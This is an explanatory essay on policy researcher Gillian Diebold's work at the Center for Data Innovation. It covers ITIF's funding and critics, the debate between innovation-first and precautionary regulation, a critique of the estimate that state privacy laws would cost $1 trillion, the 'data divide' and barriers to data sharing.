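# Gillian Diebold on data policy and AI regulation

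## Gillian Diebold and the Center for Data Innovation

Gillian Diebold is a policy researcher who wrote about data, privacy law and artificial intelligence (AI) in the early 2020s for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that is part of the larger Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). Most of her work there dealt with how the United States should govern personal data and what happens to people about whom little useful data exists. She generally favored collecting and sharing more data, under one national privacy law instead of a different law in each state.

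Her pieces are advocacy. They recommend policies to lawmakers and agencies, and they start from a view of technology and regulation that ITIF set out two years before her first known article. To judge them, a reader needs to know that view, who funds ITIF, and a little privacy law.

### Career and publications

Diebold earned a bachelor's degree in communication and political science at the University of Pennsylvania. She was a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, where she focused on data policy and digital inequalities, according to the Center's *Gillian Diebold* page. ITIF's *Gillian Diebold* page now lists her as a former analyst. Her published work goes back at least to April 2021, when she wrote *The Need for Proactive Policies to Support Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (Diebold, 2021). The last piece listed in ITIF's *Publications*, on models for data sharing, is dated October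 2, 2023.

Diebold's most substantial work for the Center is in her reports. One, which she co-authored, estimated that fifty differing state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. In *Digital Equity 2.0* (2023), she and Daniel Castro, then the Center's director, developed the idea most closely associated with her, the data divide. This is the gap between people and communities who are well represented in useful data and those who are not, with the disadvantages that follow. Two more reports followed in September 2023, one comparing national data policies and one on barriers to data sharing in the United States.

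She also drafted formal comments for the Center to submit to governments. In 2023, these went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, on data for the bioeconomy and on national AI priorities, and to the European Commission, on population and housing statistics. Because they represent the Center's position, they are weaker evidence of her own thinking than a signed article. Her shorter commentaries that year covered AI in schools and China's new data agency. ISE Magazine's *Gillian Diebold* page shows that she also contributed to the trade press.

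In early 2022, Diebold interviewed company founders and managers for the Center for Data Innovation's "5 Q's" series. Her guests that spring included people from Querium and Novakid, both listed under education, a subject she returned to a year later. Journalists then began to interview her, first about the data divide for ITSPmagazine in ITIF's *The Data Divide* (2022), and later about national data strategies on public radio in Marketplace's *How countries around the world shape their data policy* (2023). In February 2023, she spoke at a meeting of senior officials of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. A search found no congressional or state testimony by her.

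She seems to have since moved into academic research. The *Gillian Diebold* page at Pennsylvania State University's Bellisario College of Communications describes a first-year doctoral student with the same name and the same Penn degree, plus a master's from the Oxford Internet Institute. The page does not mention the Center, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. This Diebold studies how corporate interests shape public understanding of AI, and critics ask a similar question about the Center.

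### The Center, ITIF and their money

The Center for Data Innovation has staff in Washington, London and Brussels. According to its *About the Center* page, it promotes policies "designed to maximize the benefits of data-driven innovation" in business and government. ITIF gives the Center some credit for the OPEN Government Data Act, signed in 2019, which permanently requires the federal government to publish open data.

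Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and ran it for twenty years. Castro succeeded him on May 4, 2026, as ITIF (2026) announced, so Diebold's former director and co-author now leads the whole institution. ITIF describes itself as nonpartisan. It believes that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that the purpose of economic and technology policy is to raise income per person. It isn't libertarian, since it wants public money for research and skills and wants governments to help workers whom new technology displaces. ITIF also believes that policies that put individual self-interest ahead of the broader public interest are almost always harmful. This matters a good deal for privacy, because someone who regards control over personal data as a fundamental right starts from nearly the opposite view.

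ITIF's *Our Supporters* page lists donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, the AI developer Anthropic and the chipmaker NVIDIA, as well as telephone companies, drug makers, Walmart and several charitable foundations. The page doesn't give amounts, so it is unclear how much of ITIF's budget comes from technology firms. The current list postdates Diebold's time at the center, but large technology companies also supported ITIF earlier. In 2021, ITIF was one of 13 groups that urged the House Judiciary Committee to reject two antitrust bills aimed at the largest platforms, and Gizmodo's *Here's Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks* noted that Amazon, Facebook and Google were among its supporters.

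SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinational companies, makes the fullest version of the complaint. Its *Innovation or irrelevance* places ITIF and the Center in a network of industry-funded organizations that repeat one message in Brussels, that regulation kills innovation. ITIF told SOMO that this was "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense" and that SOMO was avoiding the substance of ITIF's analysis. ITIF also said that it would have reached the same conclusions without industry funding and that it had criticized major technology companies. SOMO replies that companies choose to fund analysts whose work tends to support them, even if those analysts believe what they write.

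That rejoinder seems right to me as far as it goes, and ITIF's answer does not quite meet it.

ITIF can point to cases such as X's lawsuit against advertisers, which ITIF (2024) called fundamentally flawed. But there it was defending other companies' freedom to spend their advertising budgets as they liked. Support for a rule that its largest donors opposed would be better evidence. ITIF also holds that laws should treat firms alike whatever their size, and one of the 2021 bills applied only to platforms worth at least $600 billion. Both this principle and its donors' interests gave ITIF reason to oppose the bill, so we can't infer its motive from its opposition. The funding doesn't refute any of Diebold's arguments, but it is a good reason to check the assumptions behind any figure that suits the donors.

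### Innovation first, and the case for precaution

The Center for Data Innovation generally favors an innovation-first approach, which allows new technologies by default and aims rules at demonstrated harms. The opposite approach, precautionary regulation, restricts a technology because it might cause harm, before anyone has shown that it does. Precaution entered policy through environmental protection, and *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) traces it to a 1972 United Nations conference. Some lawmakers have since explicitly proposed it for AI. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes a Hawaii bill that would require innovators to show that their technology does not cause harm.

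Castro and Michael McLaughlin opposed the precautionary principle in ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They argued that most innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks. In their view, markets, liability suits and existing law can usually handle those risks, so government should add a rule only where these will probably fail and the potential harm is more than minor. Even then, it should write the rule to hinder innovation as little as possible.

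Castro and McLaughlin also argue that caution can harm people. They cite bans on genetically modified crops, which they blame for higher food prices and for deaths from malnutrition in African countries that delayed approval. They also recall failed predictions that radio chips in passports would expose travelers to terrorists. Another of their examples is delivery robots, the subject of Diebold's 2021 article. San Francisco temporarily banned the robots from most sidewalks in 2017, then began issuing 180-day permits, with application and extension fees of more than $1,400 for a single robot.

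Castro (2023) set out the approach as a list in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, published in February 2023 while Diebold was at the Center. Castro asks regulators to judge results instead of prescribing methods. A lender, for instance, would have to show that its credit model assesses risk accurately for every protected group, but could choose its own training data. Castro also argues that an AI system should be allowed to do whatever a human may legally do. Diebold's objection to mandatory human oversight of AI in schools is similar.

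Castro and McLaughlin concede that precaution "makes sense" for nuclear power because a mistake there can be catastrophic. The dispute is therefore about which other technologies carry a comparable risk. In 2019 they were sure that AI did not, and they dismissed Elon Musk's warnings about it as nonsense. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, applies the precautionary principle to AI as a threat to human existence. Its reasoning is strong if the harm would be vast and irreversible, because proof would then arrive too late to be of use, and waiting for it would mean accepting the harm.

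Little of what Diebold wrote about involves stakes of that kind. A more modest argument for precaution applies better to school software or consumer data. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz and Laukyte (2025) invoke the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody can foresee a technology's effects early on, but by the time the effects are plain, the technology is too entrenched to change easily. They argue for early rules that regulators can adapt, and they expect such rules to help innovation by giving companies legal certainty and consumers a reason to trust. Castro had already complained that European officials offered "virtually no evidence" for the claim about trust. He has a point, but the innovation-first approach handles data harms badly because they can be hard to trace. A person refused a loan may never learn which company sold the information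 behind the decision. If rules must wait for demonstrated harm, such harms will tend to go unregulated.

Diebold's work applies the Center's position more than it defends it. Diebold and Castro write that policymakers can respond to the data divide by either holding back data-driven technologies until they are equitable for everyone or letting them prosper while working on the inequities. Offering only these two options makes the choice easy, but it leaves out many positions in between. For example, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a leading American privacy group, asks in a single sentence for limits on the collection and use of data and for law that supports the "beneficial evolution" of technology.

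### The privacy law behind the debate

The United States regulates privacy mostly by sector. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 covers health providers, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. It generally does not cover fitness apps, so a heart-rate reading that would be protected in a hospital can have almost no legal protection on a phone. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 applies to schools that receive federal education funds. It lets parents, and students once they turn 18, inspect school records, and it limits what a school may disclose without consent.

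States have begun to fill the gaps between these laws with their own. California was first, with the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018, and by late June 2024 the Free State Foundation, a think tank, counted 20 states with comprehensive laws. These differing state rules are called the state patchwork.

Europe chose a single general law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018 and covers companies and public bodies in nearly every sector. Under the GDPR, an organization needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, before it processes personal data. American law mostly permits processing unless a rule forbids it. These defaults match the precautionary and innovation-first approaches fairly well, respectively.

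The GDPR also requires data minimization, which means an organization may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. If a company can write a broad purpose into its privacy notice, the rule restrains it very little. Maryland's 2024 law is stricter and limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for the product or service the customer requested. Both rules are awkward for Diebold, who holds that some communities suffer because organizations collect too little data about them.

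Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add protections, or a ceiling, which does not. ITIF's *Comments Before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce Regarding Data Privacy* (2025) call for a single national approach that preempts state laws, because the current patchwork raises costs for organizations and confuses consumers. Privacy advocates often want a federal law too. Speaking for the Center for Democracy & Technology in *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, Givens (2023) urged Congress to pass one, partly to give businesses certainty. The two sides disagree about how strong the national standard should be. In June 2026, Fitzgerald (2026), testifying for EPIC, opposed the SECURE Data Act, a House privacy bill, arguing that its national ceiling was weaker than the weakest state law. At the hearing,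 transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing and Trade Hosts Hearing*, a supporter of the bill answered that America was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate.

The other long-running dispute is over a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a breach of the law instead of leaving enforcement to regulators. Supporters argue that an attorney general's office can pursue only a few cases and that a right means little without a remedy. Opponents fear class actions over technical violations that hurt nobody. Privacy Security Academy (2025) quotes a Republican state lawmaker who, unlike many Republicans in the US Senate, defends access to the courts as a constitutional principle. California compromised by letting consumers sue over certain data breaches and leaving the rest to regulators. The difference is large for companies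 because private suits add litigation costs to compliance costs.

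## The estimated cost of 50 state privacy laws

*The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) estimates that 50 differing state privacy laws could cost businesses $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. The estimate counts only what each law would cost businesses in other states, such as an Ohio retailer that must follow California's rules because it has customers there. Only California, Virginia and Colorado had comprehensive privacy laws at the time, so the figure is mostly a projection.

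The three authors don't say who did which part. Luke Dascoli was an economic research assistant at ITIF, so crediting Diebold with the statistics would be a guess. ITIF discloses that TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, paid for part of the work.

### How the model works

Castro and his co-authors first listed the privacy laws that states passed between 2003 and 2021 and recorded the restrictions in each, such as a right to see one's data, a right to delete it, or a duty to assess risks. A state's restrictiveness score is the number of its own restrictions plus those of every other state, each multiplied by that other state's share of the market. A state's market share is the average of its shares of national retail trade, finance and insurance, and advertising spending in 2019. If a state with a tenth of the market passes ten restrictions, its own score rises by ten and every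 other state's score rises by one. They used market share as a stand-in because they found no public data on trade between states by industry or on how many firms operate in several states.

Privacy law should matter more to an insurer than to a mine, so the authors gave each industry a data-intensity modifier, the natural logarithm of its software spending per worker in 2013. They multiplied each state's score by each industry's modifier to get an index of how much privacy law burdens that industry in that state.

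They then ran a regression of industry earnings on this index. Their measure of earnings is gross operating surplus, which is output minus employees' pay and purchases from other firms. It falls if compliance costs rise or if firms sell less because they can't use data as they would like. The regression controls for year, industry and the size of the state's economy. With 3,984 observations, it gave a coefficient of -0.00389, meaning earnings are 0.39 percent lower for each extra unit of the index.

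The authors count ten restrictions in the CCPA. At 0.39 percent each, the estimated cost is 3.9 percent of the $1.19 trillion that California's private industries earned in 2020, or about $46 billion a year. They add $32 billion a year for businesses outside California, for a total of $78 billion.

The 50-state scenario assumes that states would adopt privacy laws on the same timetable as data breach laws, which took 15 years to reach every state. It also assumes that California, Colorado and Virginia would have ten restrictions each, eight other states four each, and the remaining 39 two each.

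| | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Years 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with privacy laws | 32 | 45 | 50 |
| In-state cost per year | $111.8 billion | $122.1 billion | $127.1 billion |
| Out-of-state cost per year | $97.5 billion | $107.5 billion | $112.2 billion |

The headline total of $1,025 billion is five years at $97.5 billion plus five at $107.5 billion. It includes the full cost of 32 state laws from the first year, even though in the scenario states adopt them over five years. The total is only $25 billion over $1 trillion, so even a modest phase-in would bring it below $1 trillion.

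### Testing the estimate

Anyone can check these steps against the published figures, and several of them don't hold up.

The regression table gives a t-value of -3.78, but dividing the coefficient by its standard error (-0.00389 ÷ 0.00115) gives -3.38. The printed p-value fits -3.38, so -3.78 is probably a harmless typing error. The standard error matters more, because it implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.61 percent per unit, which would mean a headline cost of between about $430 billion and $1.6 trillion. Castro and colleagues call their result a rough projection but give no such range.

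A bigger problem is how the estimate converts a new law into units of the index. The 0.39 percent is the fall in earnings for a one-unit rise in the index, which is the restrictiveness score multiplied by data intensity. The authors apply it to one new restriction, which is right only if data intensity equals one. If an industry spends $1,000 per worker on software, its data intensity is the logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9, so one restriction would raise the index by 6.9 units and cut earnings by 2.7 percent. But the authors write that they recorded spending in millions of dollars. The same industry's data intensity would then be the logarithm of 0.001, or -6.9, and new privacy laws would raise its earnings. The authors presumably rescaled the numbers somewhere, but unless the typical industry's data intensity is close to one, the $46 billion is wrong, possibly by a wide margin.

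The regression also has no fixed effects for states, which would have accounted for lasting differences between them. Without these, anything other than the size of the economy that makes business less profitable in strict states than in lax ones can look like a cost of privacy law. Even the control for size is doubtful, because the regression uses the logarithm of earnings but not of GDP. Earnings grow roughly in proportion to GDP, so the logarithm of earnings follows a curve as GDP rises, and a straight line fitted to that curve will tend to predict too much for the largest state, California. California also has the highest restrictiveness score, so the effect attributed to its laws may come from the poor fit of the line.

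Fifty states, 25 industries and 19 years make 23,750 possible observations, but the authors used about a sixth of them. They attribute this to missing data and don't say which states or years were left out.

The score counts every restriction equally. The authors concede that some cost much more than others and say they left out weights for simplicity. Each restriction therefore adds about $4.6 billion a year to the estimate for California, and some of the items counted are strange. The authors count the creation of a privacy review body under the CCPA, although their own text credits that agency to the 2020 ballot measure that amended the act. They also count a task force on consumer privacy as a restriction in Connecticut. Virginia's 2021 law has twelve restrictions, two more than the CCPA, even though the authors call the CCPA the most sweeping state privacy law in the country and EPIC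 gave Virginia's law an F.

The authors then treat a fall in earnings as an equal fall in GDP, though the two can differ. If a retailer hires a privacy officer, its earnings drop by the officer's salary, but measured GDP may not change because that salary is also part of GDP.

### The $55 billion comparison

Castro and colleagues compare their $46 billion estimate with a 2019 assessment prepared for California's attorney general. They write that the assessment put the cost of the CCPA at more than $55 billion "annually," and that the similarity shows their own findings are accurate.

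In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019) gave a back-of-the-envelope estimate of about $55 billion for the cost of *initial* compliance. It assumes that 75 percent of California businesses must comply, at a cost ranging from $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees to $2 million for one with more than 500. The amounts came from a survey of only firms with at least 500 employees, so they describe the total as an upper bound.

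The $55 billion estimate is an upper bound on a mostly one-time cost, so it doesn't support ITIF's estimate of a similar cost every year, which would total $460 billion for California businesses over a decade. This doesn't mean ITIF's model is wrong, since it also tries to capture sales lost because firms have less data, which the $55 billion leaves out. ITIF's press release dropped the word "annually" and described the two estimates as aligned.

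A second cross-check adds up separate items, such as audits, lawsuits and database staff. The total cost of in-state laws in 2021 comes to $79.9 billion, compared with $95.3 billion from the regression. The similarity offers limited reassurance because about $55 billion of the $79.9 billion is lost value from having less data and less effective advertising, both scaled from ITIF's own 2019 study. The check also covers only in-state costs, and the out-of-state costs that make up the $1 trillion are not tested at all.

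Neither method includes what consumers gain. Roland-Holst and colleagues valued Californians' personal data at more than $20 billion a year, based on advertising revenue and the prices that data brokers charge. This figure measures the value of the data rather than the value of being able to withhold it, and they note that people benefit fully only if they use their new rights. The figure is crude, but judging whether a policy costs too much requires some estimate of its benefits.

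### Would one federal law be cheaper?

ITIF's press release, *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More*, compares the patchwork with one national law, but the $1 trillion is just the total out-of-state cost of the state laws. The model doesn't estimate how much a federal law would save. The saving would equal $1 trillion only if a federal law cost no more than the in-state part of the patchwork.

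The state-by-state figures allow a rough comparison between a federal law and the 50-state patchwork. Under the model, a federal law that imposed the CCPA's ten restrictions on every state and replaced all state laws would cost about $310 billion a year, more than the $239 billion estimated for the full patchwork. To save the full $1 trillion, a federal law could contain only about four restrictions, the number needed to give people the rights to see, correct, delete and move their data. Most of the saving therefore comes from weaker rules, and the model can't be used to estimate how much comes from uniform ones.

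The model doesn't measure conflict between laws. It adds up restrictions, so 50 identical laws would produce the same estimated out-of-state cost as 50 contradictory ones with the same number of restrictions. A company that has built a deletion system for California can presumably use much of it for Virginia. Tracking small differences between statutes surely costs money, including legal fees, but the estimate doesn't isolate that cost.

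State laws have turned out fairly similar so far. ITIF's *The State of Privacy*, published in June 2026, compares 21 broad state laws. Nineteen share one definition of personal data, all 21 let people obtain, move and delete their data, and all but Iowa's and Utah's also let them correct it. The laws differ more on other matters. For instance, twelve require companies to honor a universal opt-out, a browser setting that tells every website not to sell the user's data.

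The 2022 scenario had 32 states with laws by its fifth year. That year is nearly over, and only 21 states have them. The authors expected New York and Illinois to act early, but neither is among the 21. Alabama and Kentucky, which they expected to act in the scenario's last five years, already have laws. They also assumed only two restrictions for most states, while even the weakest of the 21 laws has at least three by their method of counting. The scenario therefore overestimates the number of states with laws and underestimates the restrictions in each, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

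Its estimates for small businesses have proved less accurate. The authors assigned costs to small firms by their share of payroll and estimated that Texas's own privacy law would cost small businesses in the state $1 billion a year. The law Texas passed exempts small businesses, as do Minnesota's and Nebraska's.

### Illinois and the right to sue

Castro and colleagues also argue from cases, which provide stronger evidence. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data such as fingerprints or face scans, and it lets individuals sue. In 2019, the state's supreme court held that individuals could sue without showing any harm. Plaintiffs filed around 300 suits that year, and the number of cases citing the act doubled in 2020.

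Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims over software that suggested names for faces in photos, which gave almost 1.6 million Illinois residents at least $345 each. Walmart paid $10 million because it hadn't obtained written consent from workers who used a palm scanner when taking out their cash drawers, even though they could have typed a PIN instead and nobody claimed an injury. Google never fully released its Arts and Culture app in Illinois, and Nest's home devices there don't have facial recognition.

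A private right of action changes what companies do. Whether that is a cost depends on the product. The authors' list of companies driven out of Illinois includes Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition built on photos gathered from the internet, and many residents would call its departure a success. The Walmart case supports their argument better, since few people other than the lawyers seem to have gained much from it.

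The authors' itemized estimate attributes only $1.4 billion of the $79.9 billion total, less than 2 percent, to lawsuits. That figure leaves out products that companies withhold for fear of being sued, but it is still low for something they make one of their two priorities for Congress.

### The argument in Congress

Their other priority is preemption. Castro and colleagues also wanted a federal law that generally lets people opt out of data collection instead of requiring companies to ask first. They opposed data minimization, limits on how long companies keep data, and rules restricting its use to a stated purpose, arguing that businesses often don't know what they can learn from data until they have analyzed it. In 2026, ITIF recommended much the same, except that it accepted requiring affirmative consent for sensitive data and asked that companies be guaranteed a chance to correct violations.

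The $1 trillion estimate supports, at most, the case for uniform rules. A strict national law would also end the patchwork of state laws, and Congress considered one in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act combined preemption with real limits on data collection and a restricted right to sue. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2, but it never became law. EPIC disliked the preemption clause but backed the bill because it judged the bill's rules largely stronger than the states'.

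EPIC opposes the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413) for the opposite reason. The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of some uses, and it would require consent for sensitive data. But it has no private right of action, and regulators would have to give a company 45 days to fix a violation before acting. In *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, Fitzgerald cited Texas's suit accusing the insurer Allstate of secretly collecting and selling location data. Under the bill, she argued, such a company could stop when caught and pay no penalty. She also objected that the bill's only limit on collection is that it must serve purposes the company has disclosed, which leaves a parent whose child's soccer league requires an app with no choice but to accept its terms.

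Fitzgerald made a historical argument about preemption. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the Video Privacy Protection Act and several other federal privacy laws let states pass stricter rules, and no wave of state laws followed. This is decent evidence that a federal minimum standard need not produce chaos. But those laws cover narrow subjects, and states have been far more willing to pass general privacy laws. Fitzgerald's answer is that a high enough minimum would leave states little reason to add anything.

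Supporters of the bill say it extends what states have already done. At a subcommittee hearing on June 3, 2026, Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses were struggling with differing state rules, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Fitzgerald replied that industry had done much to shape the state laws. She quoted Whitney Westerfield, a Republican state senator in Kentucky, who said in 2024 that the same chamber, informed by some of the country's biggest companies, had demanded that his stronger bill not advance.

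A search found no action on the SECURE Data Act after that hearing, so its status in December 2026 is uncertain. Meanwhile, states have continued to pursue their own laws. Two days after the hearing, WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026) reported that the Massachusetts House had voted 146 to 0 for a bill that would ban the sale of precise location data and, in some cases, let individuals sue.

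## The data divide and barriers to data sharing

Diebold opposes strict privacy law partly because of its cost to business, but she also argues that some people suffer because organizations know too little about them. Medicine based on genetic databases helps patients less when the databases include few people of their ancestry. A renter who always pays on time may still have a poor credit score because nobody reports those payments to the credit bureaus.

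Diebold took the idea of a data divide from the Center's earlier work. Castro's *The Rise of Data Poverty in America* (2014) defined it as the social and economic inequalities that may result when nobody collects or uses data about a person or community. Castro also suggested the term "data desert" for places where this happens, according to the USC Bedrosian Center's *Stranded in a Data Desert?* Diebold's *Closing the Data Divide for a More Equitable U.S. Digital Economy* (2022) repeats his definition and adds a second, in which the divide is the gap in data itself. Counting who is in a dataset can show a gap, but showing that the gap causes an inequality requires tracing the harm back to the missing data, which Diebold does for only some of her examples.

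### Who is missing, and from what

Diebold distinguishes data that is unrepresentative, describing some people less well than others, from data that is unavailable. In her example, a city puts pollen monitors in four of its five neighborhoods and builds an app that forecasts each user's allergies from their medical record. People in the fifth neighborhood get bad forecasts. People whose records don't mention their allergies get no forecasts. People with tree pollen allergies also get none, because the monitors measure only grass and weed pollen. Diebold treats both improving the monitoring and filling in the medical records as ways to close the data divide. More and better monitors would help the fifth neighborhood and people with tree pollen allergies without revealing anything about anyone, but filling in the records takes personal information, which raises a privacy question.

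Some of Diebold's best evidence concerns gaps in data about places. More than 120 million Americans live in counties where the Environmental Protection Agency doesn't monitor fine-particle pollution, often because the legal minimums for monitoring depend on population. When a Philadelphia refinery exploded in 2019 and released 5,000 pounds of hydrofluoric acid, the agency's air quality index showed nothing significant.

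Her evidence on income is weaker. She offers Chicago's Array of Things, a network with 126 sensor nodes in 2020, as an example of a divide between rich and poor neighborhoods. But by her own account, the sensors were likely to be in the richest and poorest tenths of census tracts and missing from those in between.

The figures for schools and hospitals have a different weakness. They show that data systems are weak, but they are little evidence of a divide between groups of people, since rich and poor families alike lack linked school records in a state that doesn't have them. Every state except New Mexico has received federal money for a system that follows students from early childhood into work, yet only 17 states and the District of Columbia had a fully linked one in 2017. In health care, 90 percent of nonfederal acute care hospitals used certified electronic records by January 2022,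 but only 55 percent of hospitals used such systems to exchange patient data, and 73 percent had trouble exchanging it with a different system.

Diebold argues that credit bureaus give many people misleadingly low scores by leaving out rent, utility and phone payments, though she doesn't estimate how many. One obstacle is the Privacy Act of 1974, which stops the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) from reporting public housing tenants' on-time rent without their consent. A 2020 HUD study she cites found that reporting full rental histories benefits these tenants and makes their scores more accurate. But a full history includes missed payments, so reporting it would probably lower some tenants' scores, and the consent requirement lets tenants decide whether to take that risk.

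Other writers use "data divide" for different problems. In Fortune (2022), it is mainly the gap between the fast-growing commercial use of data and its much slower use for social and environmental ends. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, used it in *The Data Divide* (2021) for the gap between people who have access to data-driven technologies and feel some control over them, and people who don't. By that definition, someone can be disadvantaged even if companies hold thousands of accurate records about them. In Diebold's scheme, such a person mostly counts as one of the "data haves," although she supports rights to move and correct one's data.

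### Is data like broadband?

Diebold and Castro model their answer on the response to the digital divide, the gap between people with and without internet access. Companies built networks without waiting until every household could have access, while the government subsidized connections. Broadband subscriptions rose from roughly 65 percent of Americans in 2010 to 90 percent of households in 2019, though the rise is approximate because one figure is for people and the other for households. Diebold and Castro want policymakers to treat data-driven technology the same way.

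The analogy is partly right, because withdrawing a diagnostic tool that works for most patients hurts them and does nothing for the rest. But a household without broadband is no worse off, at least at first, when its neighbor gets a fast connection, whereas a tool built on other people's data can harm a patient. Diebold conceded in 2022 that data-driven decisions may be "wrong or harmful" for people the data leaves out. As a middle course between holding the technology back and letting it spread, a hospital could use the tool only for the groups of patients it has been tested on, while collecting data on the others.

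Being in a dataset also carries risks that having broadband doesn't. People choose broadband and can cancel it, but they often don't choose to appear in a dataset and can't recall the copies. Diebold mentions what the scholars Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein call the "paradox of exposure," in which the groups with the most to gain from being in the data, such as undocumented immigrants, also face the greatest risk from it. She uses the paradox to explain why such people avoid surveys but doesn't discuss whether they are right to.

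In Washington, D.C., microphones that alert the police to gunfire cover about a quarter of the city, mostly in lower-income neighborhoods. These neighborhoods have more data than the rest of the city, but whether that helps them depends on what the police do with it. Diebold and Castro present gunshot detection simply as better data collection and recommend that cities run pilot programs for it.

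Two practical differences further weaken the analogy. Broadband is much the same from any provider, but, as Diebold pointed out in 2022, another person's health records are no use to a patient, so there is no single product to subsidize. The federal government also funded broadband heavily, and one program alone received $42.45 billion, while Diebold and Castro did not estimate the cost of their plan.

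They admit that collecting more data without improving its quality will "create needless surveillance," but they would eliminate data minimization clauses, the main legal check on needless collection.

### Health care as a test

Health care is the best test of the idea because missing data there can clearly cause harm. Most participants in genomic research are of European descent, which limits what precision medicine can do for everyone else. A review of more than 1,400 clinical trials with over 300,000 participants found major gaps in women's participation in trials on heart disease, psychiatric disorders and cancer. Some drugs have left the market because of effects on women that trials missed. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, only 20 states published separate figures for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, so these communities couldn't judge their own risk.

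Diebold and Castro partly blame privacy law, and their explanation is believable. Getting consent costs money, so researchers with a fixed budget study the people whose consent is cheapest to get. Diebold and Castro want Congress to reform HIPAA so that hospitals can share records more easily for care and research, though they don't say which provisions should change. In *Overcoming Barriers to Data Sharing in the United States*, Diebold (2023) is more specific and criticizes HIPAA's rule that professionals share only the minimum necessary data, because it can hinder genomic research, where some races are already underrepresented. But the rule applies equally to all patients, so it can't explain why the databases contain mostly data from people of European ancestry. She also suggests that health officials might identify more cases in which outside researchers could see patients' records without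 prior authorization.

Loosening the rules on sharing patient records could backfire. Diebold herself cites a study in which Black adults' lingering distrust of the health care system was a primary barrier to joining research. Looser rules would add these patients' existing records to the data, but they might give people a new reason to avoid trials or tell their doctors less.

Data donation avoids this objection because it is voluntary. Diebold and Castro want the government to require every certified electronic record system to let patients donate their data to medical research. However, some groups may donate less often than others. Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of patients, and 4 percent of its members donate, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. The group would supply only 9 percent of the donated data. The larger dataset would still include more of the group's members than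 before, which may be enough to study a common disease. But it wouldn't be representative without targeted recruitment, which Diebold recommended for government surveys in 2022.

Portable records help make health data more available. Under the HITECH Act, a federal law on health technology, patients can already request their records in machine-readable form and send them to any third party they choose. This helps patients who change hospitals, but it does less for people who rarely see a doctor, because they have few records to transfer.

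The claims for synthetic data, which a program generates to match the statistical patterns of a real dataset, are too strong. Software companies can use it to test medical record systems without seeing real patients' data, and the Census Bureau uses it in a public map of where people work. Diebold and Castro also want agencies to use it to fill "critical data gaps." But a program that learns from records with very few Native Hawaiians has very little to base realistic new records on. It can add rows that make the dataset look balanced, but those rows carry no new information about Native Hawaiians' health. Synthetic data doesn't guarantee privacy either, because a program that fits the original data too closely can reproduce parts of it.

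More data also can't correct a model that predicts the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care, and less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Correcting the disparity in risk scores would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. More records of the same kind would only have helped the software predict unequal spending more accurately.

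Wrong labels for race and ethnicity cause a related problem. Diebold reports that both doctors and government surveys misclassify people, and that census takers used to record many American Indians as white unless they were formally enrolled in a tribe. Anyone who uses such records to check a model for bias will compare the wrong groups. Correcting the records fits Diebold and Castro's call for better data as well as more of it, unlike the fix for the cost-prediction error, which was to have the model predict something else.

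### Why organizations keep data to themselves

Much useful data already exists, but the people who could use it often don't hold it. The Center published Diebold's two reports on this problem in September and October 2023, after she had left. Its press release, *New Report Urges Policymakers to Address Barriers to Data Sharing* (2023), quotes her as saying that effective sharing "needs to be the norm." Data doesn't run out when others use it, so in principle society should lose little by sharing it.

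Diebold puts most weight on legal barriers. Under the Privacy Act, a federal agency needs a person's written consent to give their record to another agency, unless one of 12 exceptions applies. Agencies that match databases to decide who qualifies for benefits must notify people and let them contest errors. She lists this as a restriction, but it also protects poor people from losing benefits through a mistaken match. FERPA, HIPAA and similar laws restrict data sharing by schools, hospitals, banks and children's websites. She and Castro had praised the federal privacy bill in May, but by September she described it as a barrier because it limited sharing to what was necessary.

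Some evidence suggests that Diebold overestimates the law's importance. O'Hara and Medalia, two Census Bureau researchers writing in the *Annals of the American Academy of Political and Social Science*, found that the primary barriers to data sharing between federal agencies were "perceived legal barriers and actual financial barriers." Similarly, Diebold and Castro report that most educational institutions assume FERPA covers all their data, although it covers only information that directly identifies students. If the obstacle is a misreading of the law, guidance and template contracts should help more than a new statute, without reducing anyone's privacy. Diebold does recommend model contracts, which are probably her most useful proposal here.

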